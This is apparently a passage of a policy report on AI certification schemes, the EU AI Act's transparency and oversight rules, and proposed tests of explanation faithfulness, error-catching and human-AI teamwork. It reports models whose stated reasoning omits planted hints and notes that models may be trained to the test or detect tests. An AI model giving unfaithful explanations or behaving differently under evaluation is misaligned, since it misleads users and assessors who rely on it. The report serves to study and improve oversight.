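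So a label that raises trust regardless of the product's quality doesn't repair the market, and for a credence good it can make matters worse. The label experiments can't rule this out. Pfeuffer assigned the traffic lights at random to invented products, and people still trusted the green ones more. This was reasonable, since she had told them that the colours reflected the European Commission's criteria for trustworthy AI. The experiment therefore measured how readily people believe a label, not whether believing it leads them to better products.

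Adding detail to a label doesn't solve this either. In the second study by de Almeida and colleagues, the seal that listed principles such as transparency earned more trust than the plain one, but it didn't show how well the system met any of them. A certifier could likewise add the word "explainable" without showing how well the system explains itself. Customers who take the word as proof may also check the system less, which would increase over-reliance.

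Researchers could test labels better by attaching them to real systems that differ in quality and counting how often people choose the good ones. Suppose 100 people consider a good assistant, another 100 consider a bad one, and without labels 40 in each group decide to use it. These invented results show how two labels might compare:

| | Use the good system | Use the bad system | Total users |
|---|---|---|---|
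| No label | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Seal on both systems | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Accurate label | 60 | 20 | 80 |

Putting the seal on both systems gives neither developer an advantage, while the accurate label triples the ratio of the good system's users to the bad one's. But a certifier or trade body that looked only at total use would prefer the seal.

In the experiment by Erlei and colleagues, accuracy scores had much the same effect as the accurate label. People handed over about as many decisions as before but gave more of them to good systems, so more answers were right. A survey that measured only whether people wanted to use AI would probably have missed this benefit.

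## What existing standards and certificates require

A company can hold several respected AI certificates and still sell a product that users can't understand or correct. Most existing schemes examine how a company manages its AI or list the information it should provide. None of the main ones sets a minimum for how faithful explanations must be or how many of the AI's mistakes users must catch. The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring interpretability and human involvement, for uses such as hiring and lending. Those requirements don't apply until December 2027, and most developers will assess their own products.

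### Certifying a company, a product or a person

A standard is a published set of requirements or methods. Certification means an independent body has confirmed that a company's management, a product or a person's training meets a standard.

Suppose a software firm sells a hiring assistant that ranks job applicants. An auditor can check whether the firm has a procedure for handling complaints about the assistant. A tester can check whether the assistant's explanations match what it computed. An examiner can check whether a recruiter knows that people tend to defer to software. The firm could pass the audit and the recruiter could pass the exam without anyone testing the explanations.

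### Auditing a company's management

The best-known certificate for companies is based on ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. A company that follows it must set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, and correct problems. An annex lists 38 controls, such as keeping event logs and giving users the information they need. The company decides which apply and must justify leaving out the rest.

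Auditors from an outside certification body first read the company's documents, then interview staff and sample records. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. The auditors look for evidence that the company follows suitable procedures, but they don't have to test whether anyone can understand the product's outputs.

Another annex suggests explainability as one of the objectives a company might adopt. A company could adopt it and set a target that 80% of users say the explanations help them understand how the AI reached its answer. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, the full reasoning trace would have missed that target, while the one-sided argument would have met it despite having no connection with the AI's own reasoning. An auditor could correctly record that the company had set an objective, measured it and met it.

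In January 2025, Anthropic announced that it had earned this certificate. A month later it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model whose reasoning usually left out the planted hints in the tests by Chen and colleagues. The certificate covers Anthropic's management and didn't require anyone to measure faithfulness. Good management may still help indirectly, since a company that keeps logs and investigates complaints is more likely to discover that its model's explanations are wrong.

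### IEEE's ladder of transparency

The engineers' association IEEE has a standard that applies to products, IEEE 7001-2021. Winfield, Booth and colleagues, who helped to write it, described the draft in *IEEE P7001* (2021). It has separate scales for users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each scale runs from 0 to 5. The one for users looks like this, with invented examples from the hiring assistant:

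| Level | What the user gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | A score with no guidance |
| 1 | Written information on how the system behaves in different situations | A manual says that long gaps between jobs lower the score |
| 2 | The same information in interactive form | The recruiter practises on sample CVs |
| 3 | A brief explanation, on request, of what the system has just done | She asks why an applicant scored 48 |
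| 4 | A brief explanation, on request, of what the system would do in a given situation | She asks what the applicant would score with two more years' experience |
| 5 | Continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and situation | The display adds detail when a score is close to the cutoff |

The levels are specific enough for a buyer to write into a contract. A hospital could require level 3 for its doctors and a higher level for accident investigators, who need more detail than a doctor has time to read.

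Winfield and colleagues define transparency as requiring information that is honest and relevant to the causes of what the system did, which is close to requiring faithfulness. But the ladder sets no minimum faithfulness rate, and an assessor can confirm that a "why" button exists far more easily than that its answers are honest. Level 4 is easier to check than level 3. For example, if the assistant predicts that two more years' experience would raise the score to 63, the recruiter can add those years to the CV and check the new score.

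A higher level also isn't always better for the user. In the experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, people who read the AI's full reasoning did worse, so a developer that moved from level 3 to level 5 could raise its rating while making recruiters' decisions worse.

IEEE also runs a certification programme, CertifAIEd, with criteria for transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. For a product, the developer supplies evidence on the criteria that apply, a trained assessor evaluates it, and a certifier decides whether to award the mark. This is more relevant than a management audit because it examines a particular system, but much of the evidence is still documentation, such as a record of what the developer tells users.

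IEEE certifies people under the same name, through an exam on applying the ethical criteria to AI systems. A recruiter who passes should be able to ask better questions about her AI hiring assistant, but her training won't help her find out how it uses a CV if the product doesn't show this.

### Definitions and tests without a certificate

Some of the most useful documents on explanations don't lead to a certificate. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* in 2021:

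- Explanation: the system gives evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- Meaningful: the intended audience can understand them.
- Explanation accuracy: they correctly reflect why the system produced the output, or how it works.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions its designers intended, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

NIST's third principle is faithfulness, though NIST calls it something else. NIST also makes clear that a system can satisfy the first principle with an explanation that is wrong or unintelligible, so a seller who promises only "explanations" hasn't promised that they will be correct or understandable. NIST wrote the principles as guidance, with no passing threshold and no inspectors to check compliance.

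ISO/IEC TS 6254, published in 2025, describes methods for making AI systems explainable and the purposes they suit. ISO/IEC 12792, published the same year, classifies the information that a developer might disclose about a system, its model and its data. The two documents should help a buyer and a developer agree on what "explainable" or "transparent" means in a contract. But a developer could accurately disclose every type of information in ISO/IEC 12792 and still sell an opaque neural network.

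Singapore's AI Verify comes closer to measurement. The country's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched it in 2022 and released the software for free in 2023. It covers 11 principles. Companies answer questions about their processes and provide documents. They can also run technical tests of the model's fairness, robustness and explainability.

The explainability test estimates how much each input contributed to the model's outputs. For a hiring model, the report might show a bar chart with years of experience at the top and postcode near the bottom. A large bar for age could reveal a serious problem. But the test doesn't grade the explanation or set a passing score, and the company usually runs it itself. The original software was built for conventional models that work on tables or images, so it can't run this test on a hiring assistant based on a large language model.

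### What the EU requires of high-risk systems

The AI Act turns some of these ideas into law for "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software and credit scoring as examples. Developers who sell in the EU must comply, wherever they are based. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended text.

Under Article 13, developers must make a system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. They must also supply instructions that cover its accuracy, known risks and human oversight arrangements. The instructions must describe, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information that explains its output. A developer whose system lacks this ability might argue that it has nothing to describe, but it would still have to meet the general transparency duty.

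Article 14 concerns the person in charge. Developers have to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them during use (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*). As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
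- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- intervene or stop it safely.

This is the strongest requirement for human-partnered design in any of the schemes. Meeting it also takes some interpretability, because people can't interpret an output correctly without knowing something about how it arose. But the list describes abilities, and appropriate reliance depends on how people use them. The testers in Anthropic's experiment could reject any command, but they approved most of the dangerous ones. A developer could document a reject button, a warning about over-reliance and a training leaflet without knowing whether reviewers catch anything. The word "effectively" gives a regulator grounds to ask for results, but developers have to guess how much effect is enough until regulators or standards settle it.

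The Act also indirectly rewards human-partnered design through an exemption in Article 6. A system on the high-risk list can be exempt from the requirements if it poses no significant risk and does only limited work, such as improving work a person has already finished or preparing material for a human assessment. For example, a tool that polishes a teacher's written feedback might qualify, but one that grades the exam would not. The developer saves the cost of compliance but still has to document why the system qualifies and register it. AI hiring tools will rarely benefit because the exemption doesn't apply to systems that profile people.

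Many hiring assistants also depend on another company's language model. From December 2027, the two companies must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the assistant's developer needs to comply. The 2026 amendments added fines for breaching this duty. The assistant's developer might use the requirement to ask for more than the summaries of reasoning that ordinary users see. The law doesn't mention reasoning traces, so the model's developer could reply that test results and a list of known faults are enough.

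### A right to an explanation

Under Article 86 of the AI Act, someone affected by a high-risk system's output can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* limits this right to the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring and credit, and excludes critical infrastructure. The decision must also have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

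Article 86's right to an explanation covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of" the AI's output, so a firm can't avoid it by having a person make the decision, as it can with the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. A rejected job applicant could ask for an explanation even if a recruiter had made the final choice. Where other EU law already gives her the same right, as it does for many fully automated decisions, she has to use that law instead.

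This could create demand for interpretable products. An employer that expects such requests will want a supplier that can help answer them, as American lenders want software that identifies the reasons for a refusal. But Article 86 doesn't mention faithfulness or any way to test it. An employer might reply that the AI ranked the applications and that lack of experience was the main reason, without knowing whether experience affected the ranking.

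The European consumer federation BEUC wants a more demanding interpretation. Its *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. An applicant can't do that if the reason she's given for her ranking isn't the real one, so courts that accepted BEUC's view would probably have to consider whether explanations are faithful.

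### The dates after the 2026 amendments

The EU postponed most of this in July 2026. The amendments appeared in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) and took effect on 27 July. They left the wording of Articles 13, 14 and 86 alone but changed when developers have to comply:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act, but not the requirements for high-risk systems |
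| 2 December 2027 | Articles 13 and 14 for the uses in Annex III, such as hiring and credit (16 months later than planned) |
| 2 August 2028 | The same requirements for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices (12 months later than planned) |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

It is unclear whether the right to an explanation in Article 86 applies yet. The EU didn't postpone the article itself, so on paper it has applied since 2 August 2026, the date that an Austrian consumer manual gave before the amendments (Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025)). But the right only covers high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. An applicant who asked for an explanation today would probably have more success under the GDPR, if it covered her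 case.

If a developer puts a system on the market before the relevant date, the Act's high-risk rules apply to it only once its design changes significantly. Until then, the developer can keep selling the same type and model. This gives a firm with an opaque hiring assistant a reason to launch it before 2 December 2027 and then leave the design unchanged. Adding a proper explanation feature might count as a significant change and bring the whole product under the rules.

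That loophole probably matters less for assistants built on language models, because their developers often replace the underlying model, which may trigger the rules. It could matter more for a simple scoring system that a company leaves unchanged for ten years.

For medical devices and some other products, the Commission may also limit Articles 13 and 14 where existing product law gives equivalent protection. It has until August 2027 to specify those cases.

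The amendments also weakened a duty to train staff. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they have to help staff develop that knowledge, but don't have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". From December 2027, deployers of high-risk systems will still have to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act doesn't require those overseers to hold a certificate, so an employer could use IEEE's exam, its own course or a supplier's video.

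### Who checks the product

For most uses in Annex III, including hiring and credit, the developer assesses its own system, and no outsider has to test it before it goes on sale. The developer prepares technical documentation, checks the system against the requirements, signs a declaration and adds the CE mark, which manufacturers use to indicate that a product meets EU rules.

Biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, are the exception, because their developers may need an outside assessor, which the Act calls a notified body. The amended law lists the types of system that assessors can seek approval to assess, and biometrics is the only Annex III use on that list. AI in a regulated product follows the procedure for that product, so a notified body will often check a diagnostic tool as part of a medical device.

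Self-assessment is cheaper and avoids a queue for assessors. Queues are a concern because the EU gives delays in setting up its assessment system as one reason for postponing the rules. Developers also know their systems better than a visiting assessor does. But a buyer of a credence good can't rely on a developer's judgement of its own explanations.

Authorities can inspect the documents later and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (the lower figure applies to smaller companies). Whether these fines deter a developer depends on the chance of being caught. Suppose faithful explanations would cost a developer €400,000 and the likely fine for not having them is €2 million. If the developer cares only about money, it will comply when it thinks the chance of a fine is above 20%. An authority that reads documents without running the system would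 struggle to make a fine that likely, because unfaithful explanations can look faithful in the documents.

### European standards that exist so far

Developers don't have to work out for themselves what "sufficiently transparent" means if a harmonised standard settles it. The procedure has four steps:

1. The Commission asks the European standards bodies, in this case CEN and CENELEC, to write a standard.
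2. Their committees draft and approve it.
3. The Commission reviews it and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal.
4. Authorities then presume that a company following the standard complies with the parts of the law it covers, a legal effect that the Commission has described in a reply to the European Ombudsman.

The Commission asked for the AI Act's standards in May 2023. The standards bodies missed the first deadline, in April 2025, and a second, in August 2025. By October 2026, the Commission had cited only one standard, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, and the rest were still in development.

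EN 18286:2026 is a quality management standard. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle, which supports Article 17 of the EU AI Act. CEN and CENELEC adopted it in July, and it gained legal effect on 14 October (Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*). ISO/IEC 42001 covers similar topics, but the Commission hasn't cited it, so a company certified to it isn't presumed to comply with the Act.

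EN 18286 changes little for interpretability so far, although CEN-CENELEC's announcement, *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), includes the line "This standard changes everything." In the announcement, the consumer body ANEC welcomes the standard's coverage of human oversight. A company could meet the standard with sound procedures for planning and reviewing that oversight, but doing so wouldn't create a presumption that recruiters can understand its product as Articles 13 and 14 require.

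The draft standard prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight, and matters far more for this subject. If it requires developers only to document that explanations exist, the easiest way to comply may be to produce explanations that read well, whether or not they are accurate. If it requires a test with real users, thousands of developers would have to measure how often people catch the AI's mistakes.

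The delay also affects some manufacturers. Product law sometimes lets a manufacturer avoid outside assessment by following harmonised standards. For a product that contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer will have this option only if it also follows harmonised standards, or substitutes that the Commission adopts, for all the Act's requirements on the AI system itself. EN 18286 doesn't cover those requirements. So a manufacturer that wants to assess its own product will have a commercial reason to follow a standard on transparency and oversight once one exists.

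Outsiders have few ways to find out how the draft standards are developing. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness about how the standards bodies draft them (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)).

### One hiring assistant, eight schemes

The schemes differ in what they cover and who does the checking:

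| Scheme | Covers | Who checks | Evidence | Interpretability and human role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Company | Outside auditor | Policies, records, interviews | Documented, if the company includes them |
| EN 18286 | Company | Usually the company | Procedures and records | Documented |
| IEEE 7001 | Product | Developer, buyer or assessor | Features at each level | Graded by type of explanation |
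| CertifAIEd, product | Product | Assessor and certifier | Evidence against criteria | Mostly documented |
| CertifAIEd, professional | Person | Examiner | Exam | Knowledge tested, no product examined |
| NIST, TS 6254 and 12792 | Nothing | Nobody | None | Defined or described |
| AI Verify | Product and processes | Usually the company | Technical tests and documents | Inputs ranked, human role documented |
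| AI Act, hiring | Product | Developer | Technical file and declaration | Required, with no set measure |

Now suppose the firm's hiring assistant gives each applicant a score from 0 to 100. A separate language model then writes a paragraph of plausible reasons for the score, without access to the calculation. The assistant has misread one applicant's two years of parental leave as unemployment. The recruiter can't see that this lowered her score, and the software offers no way to correct the mistake. Of 1,000 applicants, 700 score below 60 and go into a folder that recruiters never open.

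The firm could earn an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and follow EN 18286 without changing any of this, if it managed its work properly. Its recruiters could pass the professional exam. With a decent manual and some practice CVs, the product could also reach level 2 on IEEE's scale for users.

The paragraph of reasons looks like level 3. An honest assessor who knew how the firm produced it would have to refuse that level, because the paragraph is unconnected to what caused the score, but an assessor who saw only the finished product might not notice the problem. Whether the product received the CertifAIEd mark would likewise depend on how far the assessor checked beyond the firm's documents. If AI Verify's software could handle this type of scoring model, its technical test might show that employment gaps lower scores, but nobody could fail the product for that.

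The system should not qualify for the CE mark from December 2027, because the recruiter can't interpret the score correctly and has no real chance to override 700 decisions that she never sees. But the firm would judge this itself. It could sign the declaration and start selling on the grounds that the recruiter is free to open the folder and ignore any score. The applicant with the misread CV might be the first outsider to question that judgement, and the explanation she received under Article 86 could be the same invented paragraph.

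### Certificates issued, and their effect on sales

Certificate counts are little help in judging demand. NIST's principles and ISO's two documents on explainability and transparency don't lead to certificates, and AI Verify produces a report. Nobody has yet had to put a CE mark on a hiring assistant under the AI Act. ISO/IEC 42001 has the most prominent certificate holders, including Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft and Anthropic. But many separate bodies issue the certificates, and ISO's annual survey relies on voluntary reporting, so worldwide totals for any ISO standard are approximate.

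Even a reliable total would need careful reading, because one certificate may cover a company's whole range of AI products or a single service, depending on its stated scope. A company can also earn a certificate without offering any explanations, so 10,000 certificates would not show that 10,000 companies had found interpretability worth paying for.

The best evidence on sales comes from an older management standard. *The Effect of Certification with the ISO 9000 Quality Management Standard* (Terlaak and King, 2006) followed American factories over 11 years. Factories grew faster after they were certified, and operational improvements didn't account for the growth. The effect was larger where buyers found it harder to learn about suppliers. The certificate seems to have worked mainly as a signal to buyers.

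AI buyers find it very hard to learn about suppliers, so ISO/IEC 42001 certification may well help companies win contracts, especially with large customers whose compliance staff look for it. The comparison with factories is imperfect because a factory's customers can inspect the parts they receive, while buyers of AI can't readily judge whether its explanations are true, even after using them. That would make the certificate more valuable to the seller and less reliable for the buyer. If customers accept a management certificate as proof of trustworthy AI, a developer can get most of the commercial benefit from the audit and has less reason to spend money on making its explanations true.

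## What a certificate would have to test

Buyers need to know whether people can predict a product's behaviour, catch its mistakes, change what it does, and get better results with it than they or the AI would get alone. Researchers have published tests for most of these abilities. Measuring users' error-detection rate to within 5 percentage points takes about 246 independent trials, which seems affordable for products used in hiring, lending or medicine. Keeping the result valid is harder, because developers update their models often and can train them to do well on a known test.

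### Six tests for an assessor

Some tests need experts doing real work, while others need only a computer. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, divided tests of interpretability into three types:

- Application-grounded tests have experts do the real task. For example, *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) suggests asking doctors to make diagnoses with a system's help and comparing their performance with a baseline.
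- Human-grounded tests have people do a simplified version of the task.
- Functionally-grounded tests involve no people and rely on a formal measure instead.

*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar ladder for collaboration. Developers would screen every model with ordinary benchmarks, refine the design with simulated users, and save tests with real people for systems close to release.

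An assessor could combine these methods into six tests:

| Test | What the assessor measures | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | How often changing a stated reason changes the output | Published |
| Prediction | How much explanations improve users' predictions of new outputs | Published |
| Error-catching | Planted errors that users catch, and right outputs they reject | Published method, new pass mark |
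| Control | Users who manage to inspect, correct, stop and undo, and how long they take | New, based on abilities listed in the EU's AI Act |
| Questions | How often the system asks when it needs to, and when it doesn't | First half published, second half new |
| Team gain | Results for the person alone, the AI alone and both together | Published |

The combination, the pass marks and the rules for re-testing below are a synthesis of this research and don't come from an existing standard.

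### Checking explanations against the system

An assessor can test the hiring assistant's explanations in the same way as a lender's, by changing the fact given as the reason and running the system again. If the assistant attributes an applicant's score of 48 to her lack of experience, adding three years' experience to her CV should raise the score.

The assessor also has to change things the explanation left out. If removing the gap in her employment raises the score by 15 points, the explanation omitted something important, even if her experience also affected the score. The test therefore needs two results: the share of stated reasons that affected the score, and the share of influential factors that the explanation mentioned. Both are needed because a developer could do well on the first alone by naming one safe reason every time, or on the second alone by listing everything on the CV.

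Planted hints serve a similar purpose for a language model. The assessor should check whether the text customers see mentions the hint, since a model can mention it in its reasoning trace and leave it out of the answer.

### Predicting what the system will do

Someone who understands a system should be able to predict it. *Explain To Decide* (2023) lists two human-grounded tests of this ability. In forward simulation, a person predicts the output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, the person works out what would have to change to produce a different output.

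An assessor could test the hiring assistant by showing two groups of recruiters the same 20 scored CVs, with explanations for only one group. Both groups then predict which of 20 new CVs will score above 60. The group without explanations is essential because 70% of applicants score below 60, so a recruiter could get 70% right by always predicting "below". If the recruiters who saw explanations get 82% right and the others get 74%, the explanations improved accuracy by 8 percentage points.

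The same list includes binary forced choice, in which people pick the better of two explanations. This test would be a poor basis for a certificate, because participants in Palod and colleagues' experiment gave their highest ratings to an argument unrelated to the AI's own reasoning.

People who can predict a system may still supervise it poorly. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people estimate apartment prices using a simple model. Participants predicted the model's output best when it used few inputs and they could see its workings. But seeing the workings made them worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. A product that passes the prediction test could therefore still fail the error-catching one.

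Prediction is also a demanding test for language models. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), Chen, Zhong and colleagues checked whether a model's explanation of one answer helped people predict its answers to related questions. The predictions were often wrong, and more plausible explanations didn't make them more accurate. The models they tested are now old, but an assessor could repeat the test on new ones.

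### Planting errors and counting catches

An error-catching test for the hiring assistant could work like this:

1. The assessor collects past applications and checks what each CV actually says.
2. She alters some of the assistant's outputs. One treats parental leave as unemployment, and another credits an applicant with someone else's degree.
3. Recruiters from the kinds of firm that would buy the product use it for an ordinary day's work, with the usual training and deadlines.
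4. She records the share of planted errors they catch and the share of sound outputs they wrongly reject.
5. A second group does the same work without the explanations.

The test has to count wrong rejections, because otherwise a recruiter who rejected everything would get a perfect score. The errors also have to be rare. If half the outputs were wrong, the recruiters would soon expect errors and check more carefully than they do at work.

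The number of trials depends on how precise the answer has to be. If *p* is the expected catch rate and *d* the acceptable margin of error, then for 95% confidence

*n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ d²*

With an expected catch rate of 80% and a margin of error of 5 points, the test needs about 246 trials (3.84 × 0.16 ÷ 0.0025). Halving the margin would take four times as many.

The formula assumes independent trials, and repeated trials by one person aren't independent. A careful recruiter catches most of the errors she meets and a tired one misses most of them, so a tenth trial with the same recruiter adds less information than a first trial with a new one. If each recruiter meets *m* errors, the results are worth only as much as

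*total trials ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)*

independent ones, where ρ measures how similar one person's results are to each other, from 0 (no more alike than different people's results) to 1 (identical). With an invented but plausible ρ of 0.2, the same 246 trials give very different precision:

| Recruiters | Errors each | Worth in independent trials | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 246 | 1 | 246 | 5.0 points |
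| 82 | 3 | 176 | 5.9 points |
| 41 | 6 | 123 | 7.1 points |
| 6 | 41 | 27 | 15.0 points |

Extra trials can't fully make up for a shortage of people. With 41 recruiters, the margin of error would stay above 5 points no matter how many errors each recruiter encountered. Anthropic's experiment avoided this problem by giving one dangerous command to each of its 1,053 testers, so its 13.6% catch rate is accurate to about 2 points.

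Varying the errors matters for the same reason. If all 246 recruiters saw the same error, such as a misread parental leave, the assessor would learn a lot about that error but nothing about others, such as wrongly credited degrees.

A measured rate of 80% could easily come from a product whose true rate is 76%. For the certifier to be confident that the true rate is at least 80%, recruiters must catch about 85% of the errors, or 209 out of 246. She needs a larger sample to find out whether the explanations helped. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 70% without explanations to 80% with them, she needs about 290 independent trials in each group.

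Nobody can ethically test whether doctors spot errors by giving real patients wrong diagnoses. *Explaining Explanations* (2018) notes that researchers can use simplified tests when they can't fully recreate the task of spotting errors in safety-critical work. An assessor could use past cases with known outcomes, though doctors may be less careful when they know they can't harm the patient. The certificate should record that the test used past cases instead of live ones.

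### Taking control, and being asked

A control test can be quite simple. The assessor gives recruiters four jobs:

- Inspect: find out what lowered an applicant's score.
- Correct: change "unemployed" to "parental leave" and check that the score updates.
- Stop: halt a batch of rejection letters.
- Undo: restore an applicant whom the assistant has wrongly removed.

The tester counts how many recruiters can stop the software without help and times them. The time matters because, if the software sends a rejection letter every two seconds, a recruiter who takes 90 seconds to find the stop button will be too late for 45 applicants. A developer who wanted a better result could hold letters for an hour before sending them. Recruiters could then also undo a decision, which a stop button can't do once the letter has gone out.

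Users also have more control if the system asks when an instruction is unclear. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, tested this along with five other behaviours that they expect to support people's control over their own lives. For each behaviour, a language model wrote 3,000 test requests, and the researchers used automatic filters to select 500 good and varied ones. They sent these to 25 models. Another model graded the replies, starting at ten points and taking some off for each fault. The average scores were low:

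| Behaviour | What a good reply does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for crucial information that the request leaves out | 24.2% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declines to become, say, the user's boyfriend | 33.0% |
| Encourage learning | Guides a student without giving the answer | 33.5% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaves a major life choice to the user | 39.2% |
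| Correct misinformation | Points out a false statement in the user's text | 39.6% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Accepts an unusual priority, such as a love of palindromes | 42.1% |

Twelve of the older models scored under 10% on clarifying questions, while four of the newest at the time scored between 62% and 81%. So developers can build models that ask clarifying questions, and they seem to have been doing so increasingly.

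Every request in that test lacked something essential, so a model that asked a sensible question every time would score very well. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that experienced users may prefer a good guess to a delay. A certifier could include an equal number of complete requests and count the needless questions. A system that asks questions in response to 80% of incomplete requests and 5% of complete ones is probably better than one that asks every time.

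Sturgeon and colleagues also had 468 people grade 900 of the replies. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the AI grader's agreement with the average human score was 0.58, while individual people's agreement with the average of the others was 0.32. This is encouraging for cheap automatic grading, but also suggests that people disagree about what a good reply looks like. A certifier could reduce the disagreement by asking graders a factual question, such as whether the assistant asked for the missing salary range.

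### Measuring the team

The last test compares the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, call this kind of test a centaur evaluation. They argue that benchmarks that exclude people push developers towards replacing them.

According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, the tester has to specify who takes part, what the person and the AI can each see and do, and how to score the result. The result is a function of two resources:

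*Y = f(K, L)*

*K* is the AI's computing budget and *L* is minutes of human time. Setting *K* to zero gives the result for the person alone, and setting *L* to zero gives the result for the AI alone. A tester can also vary *L* to measure how much each extra minute improves the result. If an assistant is right 80% of the time alone, 88% with five minutes of a recruiter's help and 89% with ten, the first five minutes add eight percentage points and the next five add only one. A buyer could use these figures to decide how much staff time to budget, which they couldn't do with a single score for the team.

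The lab's own evaluations are still in preparation, but other researchers have some results. *CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) had 45 students and recent graduates each attempt two programming tasks alone and two with an AI coding tool. People alone solved 18.9% of the tasks, the AI alone 0.7%, and the two together 31.1%, a team gain of about 12 points over people alone. The teams took 47 minutes on average, compared with 53 for people alone, when each failure was counted as a full hour.

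Luo and colleagues kept only tasks that leading AI models almost always failed, so this gain doesn't show how teams would do on ordinary programming work. A developer could likewise choose tasks that suit its product, so an independent assessor should sample them from customers' actual work. A certificate would also need a larger study, since the true rate for teams could plausibly be anywhere from 22.5% to 41.3%.

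A high score on an ordinary benchmark can't replace this test. *CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) compared how well models did seven work tasks themselves with how well they helped a weaker model do them. On five of the seven tasks, the model that did the task best was not the best helper. On average, only one model's guidance was better than no guidance.

The worker in that study was another AI, and a person might use the guidance better or ignore it when it was bad. Kulveit and colleagues recommend simulated users only for quick screening, because they probably underrepresent human biases and fatigue. Anthropic's testers became less careful during a session, and a test using simulated users that never tire would not show this effect.

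### Grades that don't hide a failure

If a certifier publishes grades for each test instead of a simple pass, each grade has to cover a wide range of scores. 246 trials per product are too few to distinguish a product whose users catch 80% of errors from one whose users catch 84%. With grades of C from 60%, B from 75% and A from 90%, luck could rarely move a product by more than one grade.

An overall average could still hide unfaithful explanations, as it could on a label. In *AI Explainability Scorecard*, Novack (2025) rates types of AI from 1 to 5 on five criteria. Large language models average 3, with 5 for how readable their explanations are and 5 for how easy they are to obtain, but only 2 for faithfulness and 1 for consistency. Novack works for Aiceberg, a company that sells explainability tools, and the scores appear to be his own judgements, since he describes no measurements behind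 them.

To keep a weak result visible, a certifier could let the lowest of the six grades set the overall one.

### When a certificate goes out of date

Model updates can quickly make these results wrong. In the tests by Sturgeon and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models scored between 89% and 94% on maintaining social boundaries, while its Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. Even small changes to a request can matter. One Claude 3.5 model scored 67% on clarifying questions, but its score fell with almost any addition to the request, including a word limit. The certificate should therefore name the exact model, the developer's standing instructions to it and the design of the screen.

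Better AI can also invalidate a result. Luo and colleagues point out that as coding agents improve, they may solve some tasks on their own that now need a person. The gain from working as a team can then turn into a loss, as it did for the expert reviewer in the earlier example.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate normally lasts three years, which would be far too long here. But a full test with hundreds of recruiters after every update would be too expensive. A compromise would have three rules:

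- After any change to the model, its instructions or the screen, the assessor reruns the tests that need no people: faithfulness, clarifying questions and the AI's accuracy alone.
- If any result changes by more than its margin of error, the certificate lapses until people have repeated the other tests.
- People repeat all the tests every year, whatever the automatic results.

If a new model wrote equally faithful explanations in a style that recruiters found harder to follow, the automatic tests would miss the change. Planting a few errors among real customers each month could give some warning.

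### Training to the test

Developers will also learn what the assessor looks for. Sturgeon and colleagues discourage maximising their scores, but a certificate would give developers a commercial reason to do so. A developer could train a model to ask a question whenever a request resembles one from the published set. The developer could also add an alert for the three kinds of error that assessors usually plant, and recruiters would catch those errors but miss the rest.

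Assessors can make it harder for developers to train to the test by writing new cases each time, keeping some types of error secret, and buying the product as an ordinary customer would. They should also compare results on published and secret cases. If recruiters catch 90% of the errors in published cases but 60% in secret ones, the developer has probably trained to the test, and the certificate should report the 60%. The cases also need to look like normal work, because a model may detect a test without any sign of it in its output.

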